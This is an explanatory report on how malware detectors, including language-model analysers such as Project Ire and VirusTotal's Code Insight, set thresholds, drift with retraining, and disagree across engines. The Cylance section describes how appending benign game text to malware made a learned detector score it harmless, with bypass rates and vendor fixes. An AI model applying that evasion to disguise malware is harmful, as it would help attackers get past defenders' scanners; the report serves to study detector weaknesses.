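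Given the same instructions, some of the eight models cleared most harmless files but missed more malware, while others flagged or passed on far more of both. Replacing one model with another would therefore change many verdicts, much as moving a threshold does. Verdicts also varied between runs of the same model. Three runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 200 files agreed on 91% of verdicts.

Sava and colleagues considered file size but did not match the two classes on it. They divided the harmless and malicious files into five size groups each, with different boundaries for each class. Both classes therefore included a spread of small and large files, but the median harmless file was 682 KB and the median malicious one 354 KB. The models also received the headers and section tables, so size could still have influenced their verdicts.

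The newest models read compiled programs much better than those in most of these tests. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, August 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering tasks on private programs that the models could not have seen in training. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the 262 program versions. By October, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had solved 88.0% on one attempt, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is higher than Zhang's, so the two tests were probably set up differently, but the improvement within OpenAI's test is large.

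Zhang also found that the AI agents were fairly insensitive to compiler optimisation and to static linking, which copies library code into a program and makes it longer. This is probably the best evidence that a model reading code can ignore some surface features, but the agents were answering questions about how programs work, not judging whether they were malware. No published malware test appears to cover GPT-6 Astra, so figures from earlier models may understate what is now possible.

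### Use by Microsoft and VirusTotal

Microsoft's Project Ire lets a language model use a decompiler and other analysis tools by itself. The system examines a file function by function, records its evidence and checks the final report against that record (Microsoft, *Project Ire*). Microsoft announced the prototype in August 2025 (Axios, *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware*, 2025) and plans to include it in Defender as Binary Analyzer.

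Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an early test on Windows drivers in which Project Ire caught 83% of the malicious files and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. The harmless drivers came from Windows Update and the malicious ones from a public database of drivers that attackers had used, so a file's source predicted its label, as in the older Windows collections. A harder test used files that would normally need an expert's review. According to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*, 89% of the files that Project Ire flagged in this test were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of the malware.

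VirusTotal ran a larger test on Mach-O files, the programs of Apple's macOS and iOS. Detectors can rely on shortcuts as crude there as on Windows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that a detector that used only file headers fell from an AUROC of 0.999 to 0.54 once the malware no longer came as universal files, which hold code for more than one type of processor. VirusTotal's Code Insight system gives Google's Gemini model a shortened description of each file, with imports, strings and summaries of selected functions. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes the system's results on all 9,981 new Mach-O files that VirusTotal received on 18 October 2025. The system used no earlier antivirus results or other outside information about the files.

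Code Insight flagged 164 files, while 67 were flagged by at least one of more than 70 antivirus products. Manual review found that 30 of the 67 were false alarms by Microsoft's product, which Microsoft corrected by the end of the month. Another three did nothing inherently malicious, but ClamAV flagged them under its policy on software from unofficial app markets. About half of the antivirus detections were therefore mistaken or debatable, and Code Insight helped to identify them.

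The language model's own error rate is much less clear. Quintero and colleagues write that it found nearly 100 files that every antivirus product had missed, which is roughly the 164 files it flagged minus the 67 that the products flagged. But if it passed the 33 disputed files as harmless, it agreed with the products on at most 34 files, and they missed at least 130 of the files it flagged. Some of these were certainly malware, including a program that stole data from Macs, which no product flagged on the first day and eleven flagged ten days later. Others were adware, game cheats and tools for generating licence keys, which not everyone would call malicious. Quintero and colleagues do not count the false alarms, and a false positive rate of only 1% would have produced almost 100 of them. They also do not report a check for missed malware among the roughly 9,800 files that neither the model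 nor the antivirus products flagged.

In one false alarm, Code Insight examined a component of Hopper, a legitimate tool for analysing programs. The component kept a connection open and accepted commands through it. Code Insight described this behaviour accurately but called the file malicious, because remotely controlled malware works in much the same way. The component was harmless as part of Hopper, but Code Insight had no information about the application it belonged to.

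## Why thresholds move and what a score then means

A false positive rate of 1% is usually a target a vendor sets before releasing a detector. The vendor runs the detector on validation files, which are harmless files kept out of training, and finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them. The product then applies that threshold to unlabelled files, where the real rate may be higher or lower.

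### Setting a threshold from harmless files

Basciano and colleagues had 2,785 harmless validation files for their language-model detectors, so a 1% limit on false alarms allowed 27. In effect, they sorted these files by score, without using any malware, and put the threshold just above the 28th-highest score. A 0.1% limit would allow only two false alarms and put the threshold just above the third-highest score, where one or two unusual programs could move it a long way.

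If the validation files are a random sample of harmless software, a threshold that produces 27 false alarms in 2,785 files has a true false positive rate of about 0.7% to 1.4%, with 95% confidence. For a threshold that produces two, the range is about 0.02% to 0.26%, so the highest plausible rate is more than ten times the lowest. The relative error depends mainly on the number of false alarms, so measuring a 0.1% false positive rate with the same relative precision as a 1% rate takes about ten times as many files. Basciano and colleagues likewise estimate that this would take tens of thousands of harmless files.

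Vendors often want even lower rates. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) write in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that products need a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. At 0.001%, about 2.8 million harmless files produce 28 false alarms. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection* that a change of 0.1% can cause an overwhelming number of false alarms because vendors run their models on hundreds of millions of machines. But most academic collections of actual programs hold only tens of thousands of files, too few to measure a change of that size reliably.

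Published detection rates can hide this problem. Researchers commonly look up the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate on the test files and report the share of malware caught at that threshold. A vendor can't do this, because the test files stand for files that the product has yet to meet. Nguyen and colleagues found that all the earlier malware studies they knew of had either made this mistake or not explained how they chose the threshold. When they set thresholds on validation files instead, they found that earlier estimates of the true positive rate could be off by 35% or more in relative terms. They proposed a measure that penalises a detector for exceeding its target:

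C = TPR − max(actual FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

A detector that catches 90% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target rate was 0.1%. If the target was 0.01%, it scores −9.1, because it produced eleven times as many false alarms as intended.

### The same threshold on other files

Basciano and colleagues fixed every threshold before testing. Their final detector, S1Mal, uses boosted trees to combine the language model's answers to 32 questions with a score from its embedding. Its threshold was meant to give a 1% false positive rate, but the rate on the test files was 1.45%, or about 89 false alarms among 6,126 harmless files instead of 61. The detectors in their main comparison had false positive rates between 0.95% and 1.91%.

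If the files were independent, 1.45% would be close to the most that chance could plausibly produce, and 1.91% would be well beyond it. But Basciano and colleagues kept all the files from each software component together, so the validation and test files came from different components. Files from the same component probably get similar scores, which would make the 2,785 files less informative than 2,785 independent ones.

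The share of malware caught changed much more. S1Mal caught 93.47% of the test malware, which came from the same collection as its training malware but from later months. At the same threshold, it caught 54.75% of the malware from SOREL-20M, a dataset released by the security company Sophos. Those files dated from early 2017, more than two years before the training malware. The AUROC fell less, from 0.9946 to 0.9453.

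Basciano and colleagues conclude that the ranking carried over to the new source and that the threshold needs to be set again for each source of files, but a new threshold would probably help less than this suggests. They had set the threshold using only harmless files, and both comparisons used the same harmless test files. Lowering it would catch more of the SOREL-20M malware but would also flag more than 1.45% of those harmless files. The loss was therefore in the ranking at the top of the scale, where nearly half of the new malware scored below the highest-scoring harmless files. AUROC averages over the whole scale, so it makes such a loss look small.

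A change to the detector's input can also shift the scores while the threshold stays the same. When Basciano and colleagues removed the readable strings from the descriptions given to their embedding classifier, the share of SOREL-20M malware it caught rose from 52.63% to 61.34%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.17% to 2.58%. The strings had mostly counted as evidence that a file was harmless, so removing them raised the scores of both classes, which had a similar effect to lowering the threshold. A vendor that removes a shortcut from a detector's input therefore has to set the threshold again before judging whether the removal helped.

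Compressing a model can also shift its scores enough to change verdicts at a fixed threshold. To fit the language model on a laptop, Basciano and colleagues stored its weights with about 5 bits each instead of 16 and shortened its maximum input. They kept the same embedding classifier and threshold. On a sample of about 1,000 files, the AUROC fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9827, but the share of malware caught fell from 90.33% to 52.19% and the false positive rate from 1.94% to 0.22%, because scores around the threshold had moved towards harmless. A company that runs a full model on its servers and a compressed one on customers' computers could therefore get different verdicts on the same file, unless it sets a separate threshold for each model.

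### New verdicts on unchanged files

A file can also get a new verdict when neither the file nor its description has changed. The vendor may have moved the threshold to reduce false alarms, which affects only files whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. New reputation data, such as a report about the publisher's certificate, may have overridden the score. Or the vendor may have retrained the model, which can change the score of any file.

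Vendors have to retrain their detectors because malware changes. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the antivirus company Avast, describes how malware authors can often test their files against the current detector, so the next wave of malware depends partly on what that detector catches. The researchers treat regular retraining as the realistic baseline for any new method, with a threshold on each model's output to control false positives. Each retrained model has its own distribution of scores, so a score of 0.8 from the new model may not mean the same thing as 0.8 from the old one.

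Retraining changes individual verdicts even if the data stay the same. Neural networks start from random weights, and different starting points produce models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers for 10.4% of the images. Malware detectors can be more consistent. When Basciano and colleagues trained S1Mal from different starting points, 1.64% of verdicts differed between two versions. In a separate set of five training runs for the embedding classifier, however, two runs stopped too early, and an average of 10.55% of verdicts differed.

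Yan and colleagues defined a measure for the harmful part of such changes. A negative flip is a file that the old model judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (number of files the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (number of files tested)

The positive flip rate measures the opposite change, from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the positive rate minus the negative one, so an update can improve accuracy while breaking many correct verdicts. Suppose an old model judges 900 of 1,000 files correctly, and its replacement corrects 50 of the mistakes but makes 30 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, with a negative flip rate of 3%. Developers whose harmless programs are now flagged, and users infected by malware that is now missed, would see only a worse product.

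In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured negative flips in detectors that they updated every three months. After each update, they compared the new model with the previous one on test apps from the current and earlier periods. One of their datasets, ELSA, held 67,500 harmless and 7,500 malicious Android apps from 2017 to 2019. Another, TESSERACT, covered 2014 to 2018.

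Ghiani and colleagues compared several ways of updating a detector. Continuing to train on the new apps alone takes the least computation. Training on all the apps collected so far takes more, and they consider it impractical for vendors that receive hundreds of thousands of new malicious files a day. They also tested positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues had developed for images. It trains on the new apps but adds a penalty when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's. In this experiment, the penalty was one and a half times as heavy for apps that the old model had judged correctly.

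| Detector and data | Update method | Malware newly missed | Harmless apps newly flagged | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, ELSA | New apps only | 3.17% | 0.48% | 84.00% |
| | All apps so far | 1.16% | 0.23% | 87.08% |
| | New apps with penalty | 1.05% | 0.13% | 83.68% |
| Small neural network, TESSERACT | New apps only | 2.92% | 0.27% | 84.89% |
| | All apps so far | 0.54% | 0.07% | 92.28% |
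| | New apps with penalty | 1.75% | 0.08% | 81.30% |
| Deeper network reading instructions, ELSA | New apps only | 7.08% | 1.84% | 76.33% |
| | All apps so far | 2.91% | 1.05% | 85.21% |
| | New apps with penalty | 3.35% | 0.20% | 63.90% |

The figures are averages over the updates. Linear detectors were less stable than the small neural network and newly missed up to 6.44% of malware after an update. Several standard methods for preserving what a model learned from earlier data did little on their own to reduce the flips, because they protect average accuracy rather than individual verdicts.

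Ghiani and colleagues emphasise the malware that escapes after an update, but new false alarms on harmless apps matter at least as much to users. ELSA has nine harmless apps for every malicious one. Among 10,000 apps in that ratio, updating the detector on new apps only would produce about 43 new false alarms and 32 newly missed malicious apps. In ordinary use, where malware is rarer still, nearly all negative flips would be false alarms.

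The penalty reduced negative flips by between 40% and 67% for malware, but part of this reduction may be because the penalised models caught less malware to begin with. A file can flip negatively only if the old model judged it correctly, and the deeper network caught only 63.90% of malware with the penalty. The penalty also made detectors slower to adapt. On TESSERACT apps from the current and later periods, the small network caught 61.91% of malware with the penalty and 70.83% without it. Training on all the data reduced flips and raised detection in every case in the table, so the penalty is mainly useful to a vendor that can't do that.

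### Verdicts and vote counts on VirusTotal

Outsiders cannot observe a vendor's retraining directly, but they can scan the same files every day and record the verdicts. Zhu, Shi and colleagues did this on VirusTotal from August 2018 to September 2019 for *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They recorded the verdicts of 65 engines, the versions of antivirus products that VirusTotal runs, on 14,423 Windows files that were new to the service. Half of the files had at least one detection on the first day.

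The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. Only 1,352 files kept the same verdict from every engine throughout, and no engine ever flagged any of them. More than two thirds of the changes came from engines changing a verdict and then reversing it at the next scan. Three engines accounted for over a third of all changes.

Zhu and colleagues looked for causes of the verdict changes using the update dates and version numbers that VirusTotal reports. About 67% of the changes coincided with an engine update, although the version number usually stayed the same. Another 3% probably occurred because VirusTotal was running old and new copies of an engine side by side. In 15% of cases, the engine gave different verdicts despite having the same date and version at both scans, and they could not explain why. The remaining 15% lacked the necessary data. Engines include rules and signatures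 as well as any learned detector, so these figures do not show how often retraining was responsible.

Researchers usually combine the engines' verdicts by calling a file malicious if at least a certain number of engines flag it. That number is another threshold, and Zhu and colleagues measured how it affected the combined verdict. With a threshold of one engine, the combined verdict changed at some point during the year for 41.6% of files. With a threshold of two, it changed for only 3.1%, because changes by different engines tended to cancel out. At very high thresholds it often changed too, for 30.2% of files at 40 engines and 45.0% at 50. A threshold of one was still the most common choice, used in 50 of the 93 research papers whose labelling method Zhu and colleagues could identify.

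The votes are also not fully independent. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines, including BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft, in which any two had nearly identical verdict histories on about 98% of the files. Some of this agreement is trivial, because many of the files had few detections from any engine, but the six also changed their verdicts on the same days. In another group, Microsoft's engine closely matched two from McAfee and one from Cyren. If one of the six engines makes a mistake, the other five may repeat it, so a file can receive six votes that are effectively one verdict. Labels that require several votes from unrelated products, like those in EMBER2024, avoid some of this problem.

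A stable vote count can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues made 80 test files by running two harmless programs through commercial tools that disguise code. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 harmless programs without disguised code. For ordinary programs, a threshold between 2 and 15 votes separated them well from the malware in the test. For disguised programs, the threshold had to be at least 45 votes for 95% of the malicious verdicts to be correct, and it then missed about half of the malware. The malware came from only four ransomware programs, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but two votes against a disguised program are weaker evidence than two against an ordinary one.

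A product's verdict on VirusTotal may also differ from its verdict on a customer's computer. Zhu and colleagues installed the desktop versions of 36 products and scanned the same test files without an internet connection. On average, the desktop and VirusTotal versions of a product disagreed on 25% of the files in one malware set and 29% in another. Most desktop versions raised fewer false alarms than their VirusTotal versions but missed more malware. Connecting to the internet changed the results of 13 products and brought the two versions' results closer together.

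Engines may have become more or less stable since 2019. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the same question with far more files in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*. Engines disagree about Android apps as well as Windows programs. *An Analysis of Android Malware* reports that no pair of engines flagged more than 52% of the samples in a collection of 2.47 million malicious apps.

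### How many alarms are correct

The true and false positive rates do not tell a user how likely it is that a flagged file is malicious. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of malware among the files scanned. If π is the base rate, the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. The first two rows of the table below use the results for S1Mal. The last row uses the best result of Nguyen and colleagues, who combined several models and caught 80% of the malware in the Sophos dataset at a false positive rate of 0.001%.

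| TPR and FPR | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.47% and 1.45% | 935 | 65 | 14,486 | 6% |
| 59.15% and 0.1% | 592 | 408 | 999 | 37% |
| 80% and 0.001% | 800 | 200 | 10 | 99% |

At the usual threshold, S1Mal catches nearly all of the malware, but about 15 of every 16 alarms are false. The higher threshold in the second row removes 93% of the false alarms but misses 343 more malicious files. Which is better depends on what happens after an alarm. A product that deletes flagged files automatically would do a lot of damage at 6% precision, whereas a quick second check could make the usual threshold the better choice.

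The 59.15% in the second row is less certain than it looks, because Basciano and colleagues chose the threshold using the test files, where a false positive rate of 0.1% allows only six false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues criticise choosing thresholds this way, and a threshold set in advance might do noticeably better or worse. The third row comes from a different dataset, so it shows the value of a very low false positive rate but not that one detector is better than another.

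Precision also varies from place to place because the proportion of malicious files differs. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that harmless files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. At that ratio, precision would be 45% in the first row and 88% in the second, with the same detector and thresholds. A test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files would give 98% even for the first row. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in use.

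### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

Many detectors give scores between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities. The scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of files scoring about 0.9 are malicious. A detector can rank files perfectly without being calibrated. If every malicious file scored 0.6 and every harmless one 0.5, the AUROC would be 1, but calibrated scores would be 1 for the malicious files and 0 for the harmless ones.

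The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers divide the files into groups by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of malware, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. When Basciano and colleagues asked the language model CLM-8B directly whether a file was malware, its answers had an error of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The embedding classifier, which they had trained on labelled files, had an error of 0.012.

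A vendor can correct scores after training by using validation files to fit a conversion from scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits steps that never go down as the score rises. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw output by a single number, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Isotonic regression reduced the error of CLM-8B's direct answers from 0.37 to 0.048, and Platt scaling reduced the embedding classifier's error to 0.006.

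These conversions keep files in the same order, apart from possible ties, so they cannot make a detector better at separating malware from harmless files. A detector can be perfectly calibrated without separating them at all, for example by giving every file a score of 0.5 on a test set that is half malware.

Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of files. Basciano and colleagues measured it as if malicious and harmless files were equally common. If malware makes up a share π of the files in use, a score s that is calibrated for an equal mix corresponds to a probability p given by

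p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

For a score of 0.9, s / (1 − s) is 9. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009, and the probability that the file is malicious is about 0.9%. If there are 80 harmless files for every malicious one, the probability is about 10%. When one file in 1,000 is malicious, a file would need a score of about 0.9999 to have a 90% chance of being malware. The formula assumes that malicious and harmless files each get the same range of scores in use as they did in validation.

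That assumption fails as malware changes. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) tracked the average confidence of two detectors on Android apps over time. The detectors were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless apps, because malware had changed more since training. A correction fitted at release would then be wrong in different ways for the two classes. Alam and colleagues wanted detectors to retrain on their own most confident verdicts. A single confidence threshold would have selected too large a share of harmless apps, so they set a separate threshold for each class.

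### Leaving uncertain files undecided

A detector can use two thresholds and abstain from giving a verdict on files that score between them. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) suggests that a security team could send such files to an analyst, run them in a sandbox or quarantine them until someone has checked them. An edit that moves a file slightly across one of the thresholds then adds or removes a further check, but does not turn a malicious verdict directly into a harmless one.

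Basciano and colleagues chose the two thresholds to decide as many validation files as possible with an error rate of 1%, counting both classes equally. S1Mal gave a verdict on 93.98% of the test files and was wrong on 1.56% of those. A simple statistical model without a language model gave a verdict on 74.81% and was wrong on 1.49% of those. For CLM-8B's direct answers, no pair of thresholds achieved 1% on the validation files. Both test error rates exceeded the 1% target because the thresholds came from a limited set of other files, which is also why the false positive rates exceeded their target.

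In the test, 6% of files fell between the thresholds and were left undecided. If harmless files in use did so equally often, a scan of a million files would leave about 60,000 undecided, four times the number of false alarms in the first row of the table above. No team of analysts could examine that many, so the undecided files would need an automatic second check.

A score near the middle can have different causes. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of similar training files. They estimate both by training several models and comparing their scores:

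epistemic uncertainty = H(average score) − average of H(each score)

Here H is entropy again, applied to the two outcomes malicious and harmless. It is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If four models all give a file 0.5, both terms are 1 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0, because the scores are identical and each indicates balanced evidence. If two give 0.05 and two give 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but each score is close to 0 or 1 and has an H of about 0.29. The epistemic uncertainty is then about 0.71, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a file. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, misjudged files and files from new malware families tended to have higher uncertainty, so these estimates can help analysts decide what to examine first.

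Yumlembam and colleagues tested whether this kind of disagreement helps when the files differ sharply from the training data. They trained detectors on EMBER and applied them to a collection that was mainly packed malware. Their system rejected a verdict if too few files in a calibration set were as unusual as the new file. The rate of wrong verdicts accepted was 22.8% when they measured unusualness by one model's probability, as earlier work had done, and 16% when they used the uncertainty of several neural networks.

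The remaining errors are hard to remove by withholding verdicts on uncertain files. Yumlembam and colleagues note that a single model can give misleadingly confident scores to files unlike those it was trained on, and that several models trained on the same files can fail on the same kinds of input. Basciano and colleagues found that some malware scored far on the harmless side of the threshold, so a rule that sends only files with middling scores for review would pass it as harmless.

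## Shifting verdicts reported in commercial antivirus products

A commercial antivirus product usually gives its user a verdict and a detection name, but no score or list of the features behind the verdict. The name sometimes indicates that a learned detector raised the alarm. Microsoft Defender appends "!ml", for machine learning, to some of its names, and Norton and Symantec products use the name Heur.AdvML.B, where "ML" presumably also means machine learning. Other names do not indicate whether the alarm came from a learned detector, a hand-written rule or the file's reputation.

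The best evidence comes from scanning two versions of a program with the same product at about the same time, knowing how the versions differ. Few people have done this carefully. Most public reports come from developers who wanted their program to run and stopped investigating once it did.

### Hello World

A "Hello World" program displays those two words and does nothing else, so any alarm about it is almost certainly false unless something has tampered with the tools that built it. In 2017 CSO Online reported that several products on VirusTotal had flagged one such program. G5 Cyber Security's summary, *Here's why the scanners on VirusTotal flagged Hello World as harmful*, lists Cylance, Sophos, McAfee, SentinelOne, CrowdStrike and Bitdefender among the vendors. CrowdStrike's alarm probably came from a learned detector, since CrowdStrike (2016) had announced that its machine-learning engine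 was the first engine on VirusTotal to work without signatures.

The 2017 file was a debug build, which contains extra checks and information to help the developer find mistakes. Developers seldom publish debug builds, so a vendor's collection of harmless files may contain few of them. That could explain the alarms, but one file is not enough to tell whether the debug setting mattered.

Three other developers compared several builds of a program that did little or nothing more than display a greeting:

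| Product | Year | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 54 engines on VirusTotal | 2015–2016 | 32-bit | 64-bit |
| Norton | 2016 | 32-bit debug | 32-bit release, both 64-bit builds |
| ESET | 2023 | 64-bit release | 64-bit debug, both 32-bit builds |

The first row comes from *Trojan in HelloWorld* (andrew7m, 2015), a post by a user of the U++ programming toolkit. After the 64-bit build passed, andrew7m went back to the 32-bit setting and got seven detections again, so a chance change in the engines between scans probably doesn't explain the difference. A Hello World program built without the toolkit raised no alarms, which suggests that the toolkit's code contributed. The seven detections may not be independent, because the post gives only one detection name for all of them, and Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with nearly identical verdicts.

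The Norton results come from a developer in the Microsoft forum thread *Visual Studio 2015 + Heur.AdvML.B* (2016). In 2020 another developer in the thread reported the same pattern with Symantec's business product and a newer version of Microsoft's compiler. *Heur.AdvML.b virus detected by Norton on a newly compiled C++ console application* (ARV, 2021) describes an exception, in which Norton flagged both the 32-bit and 64-bit debug builds of a small program that displayed facts about the computer's processor.

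Cooper (2023) tested all four build combinations and found that ESET's product deleted only the 64-bit release build. An ESET administrator replied the next day that the company had disabled the detection, and the problem disappeared. The detection was named after a particular trojan variant, and ESET could disable it separately, so it may well have been a rule or signature. If so, the case shows that hand-written detections can also depend on build settings.

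The build that looks suspicious differs from row to row, so developers cannot take any one setting as safe. Lack of reputation is unlikely to explain these differences. A product may distrust a newly built program only because it has no reputation, but all four builds that Cooper tested were new. Being new might have made every build more suspicious, but something in the files must have separated them.

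Changing the development tools can have the same effect as changing a setting. In December 2024, Defender began to flag downloads of Rockstar, an open-source project, after its developer moved from version 8 to version 9 of Microsoft's .NET platform. Beattie (2024), in *Windows Defender detects Trojan...*, reports that Defender flagged any .NET 9 program, even a new Hello World, if the developer compiled it fully to machine code in advance and put it in a ZIP file. This is among the better reports because the detection name ends in "!ml" and Beattie gives instructions for reproducing the result. Microsoft had released .NET 9 only a month earlier, so Defender's training data probably contained few harmless programs built with it. But the new version also changes much of the library code inside each program, so the comparison does not identify which part Defender reacted to.

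### Two tests from SANS

*Windows Security Blocks UPX Compressed (packed) Binaries* (Ullrich, 2022), a short technical report published by the security training organisation SANS, describes a simple test of packing on a harmless file. Ullrich converted a one-line Python program that displays a greeting into a Windows program of about 9 MB. Windows Security, which includes Defender, accepted it. Ullrich then compressed the file with the free packer UPX, and Windows Security immediately flagged and removed it.

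The compressed file triggered the alarm without being run, so the program's behaviour on Ullrich's computer cannot have caused it. Ullrich downloaded UPX from several sites to make sure the packer was genuine, and Windows Security did not flag it. The missing digital signature may have contributed, as Ullrich suggests, but the uncompressed program passed, apparently also without a signature.

The test doesn't show which effect of packing mattered, because compression changes a file's size, entropy, sections and visible imports together. It also doesn't show that a learned detector made the decision. Ullrich blames lazy signatures, and a hand-written rule against UPX would produce the same result. The finding is still consistent with the many false alarms on packed programs that Aghakhani and colleagues found in six machine-learning products.

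In the other SANS test, Kopriva changed how much memory a malicious program requested. This was the second stage of a broader comparison, which began with three C++ programs. One wrote a harmless text file, as a control for false alarms. Another wrote the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus products flag by agreement so that users can check they work. The third ran code from the attack tool Meterpreter. Kopriva built each program with both Microsoft's Visual C++ and TDM-GCC, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions, which gave twelve files to scan on VirusTotal.

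The number of engines that flagged a program depended on how Kopriva had built it, and the differences were largest for the program with the attack code. Engines detected its 32-bit versions significantly more often than its 64-bit ones. At first, fewer engines also seemed to flag programs built with Microsoft's compiler than those built with TDM-GCC. When Kopriva increased the memory request and rebuilt the malicious program, that was no longer consistently true, so the ranking of the two compilers depended on a detail of the source code.

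Each result in this test is a count of engines, which can vary from scan to scan, so small differences mean little. The count also doesn't show which products changed their verdicts. ESET's *Man Myth Malware Multi Scanning* (2011) warns against using services such as VirusTotal to rank products, and a product's desktop version may give a different verdict. Kopriva's test is good evidence that the compiler can affect verdicts, but it gives little indication of how much this matters to the user of any one product.

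### Cylance and the text of a game

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber showed that text from a popular computer game could change CylancePROTECT's verdict on a file from malicious to harmless. Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought that year, was known for relying on machine learning more heavily than its competitors. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a detector that reduced each program to 7,000 features and used a neural network to calculate a score. The score ranges from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless, the reverse of the scores discussed so far.

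The researchers added the text to malware without changing the malicious code. The score rose from −852 to 999 for Mimikatz, a hacking tool, and from −1,000 to 545 for the ransomware WannaCry, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019).

This is the clearest public case of a commercial learned detector responding to a surface feature, because Skylight ran the product's scoring component by itself, which rules out a signature or the file's reputation as the cause of the change in score. The researchers also ran altered malware on virtual machines protected by the product, and no other part of the product stopped it.

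Many of the 7,000 features depended on which pieces of text a file contained. The product also had a short list of exceptions for particular families of programs, including the game. Skylight suspected that Cylance had first added exceptions to stop false alarms and had later retrained the network to recognise such programs as harmless, giving their text too much weight. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, did not confirm this history, but told Vice that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of features learned from good files. If Skylight is right, Cylance's attempt to reduce false alarms led the product to miss malware that contained text from those programs.

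Published success rates for the alteration range from 50% to almost 90%:

| Where the figure appears | Altered malware that passed as harmless |
|---|---|
| SecurityWeek | Over 83% |
| Vice | About 84% |
| CERT Coordination Center, on Skylight's test | About 85% |
| Skylight Cyber | 88.54% |
| CERT Coordination Center, on Cylance's own test | 50% |

The first four figures probably describe the same 384 malicious files. Both the "over 83%" in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* and Vice's "about 84%" fit a result of 321 or 322 files. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, seems to have rounded that result. Skylight's 88.54% is 340 files and comes from a stronger version of the alteration, which raised the average score to 750. Vice reports an average equivalent to 630, so its figure presumably comes from the weaker version.

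The 50% figure is harder to reconcile with the others. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) attributes it to internal testing by Cylance but does not describe the files or the method. Cylance may have used different malware or a weaker alteration, or counted detections by other parts of the product. The disagreement matters little in practice, because the CERT Coordination Center considered the effort required of an attacker low at either rate.

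Three days after Skylight published its findings, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances but was not a universal bypass. The company said it had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It also said that its feature extractor would check for tampering and that its model would detect when certain features had become "proportionally overweight". The last change addresses the way harmless additions can cancel out suspicious evidence.

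The testing organisation SE Labs altered a selection of common malware at BlackBerry Cylance's request and tried it on the new version. The company's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019) reports that the product's machine learning caught every variation, but does not give the number of files. A day later, Skylight wrote that the technique still worked on the home edition. This does not contradict the SE Labs result, because SE Labs tested the business edition, which Skylight said it could not check.

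The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the specific text Skylight had used and to make similar text harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution to the general problem, and thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. The fix might also have brought back false alarms on games. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told Vice that the preference for games existed because the product had been wrongly flagging them. SE Labs tested only malware, so its results could not show whether those false alarms returned.

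The result also does not apply directly to other products. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*) that the effect would depend on how heavily a product relied on its learned model, and that Symantec and Trend Micro relied on theirs too little to be at risk in the same way.

### Text changes and VirusTotal engines

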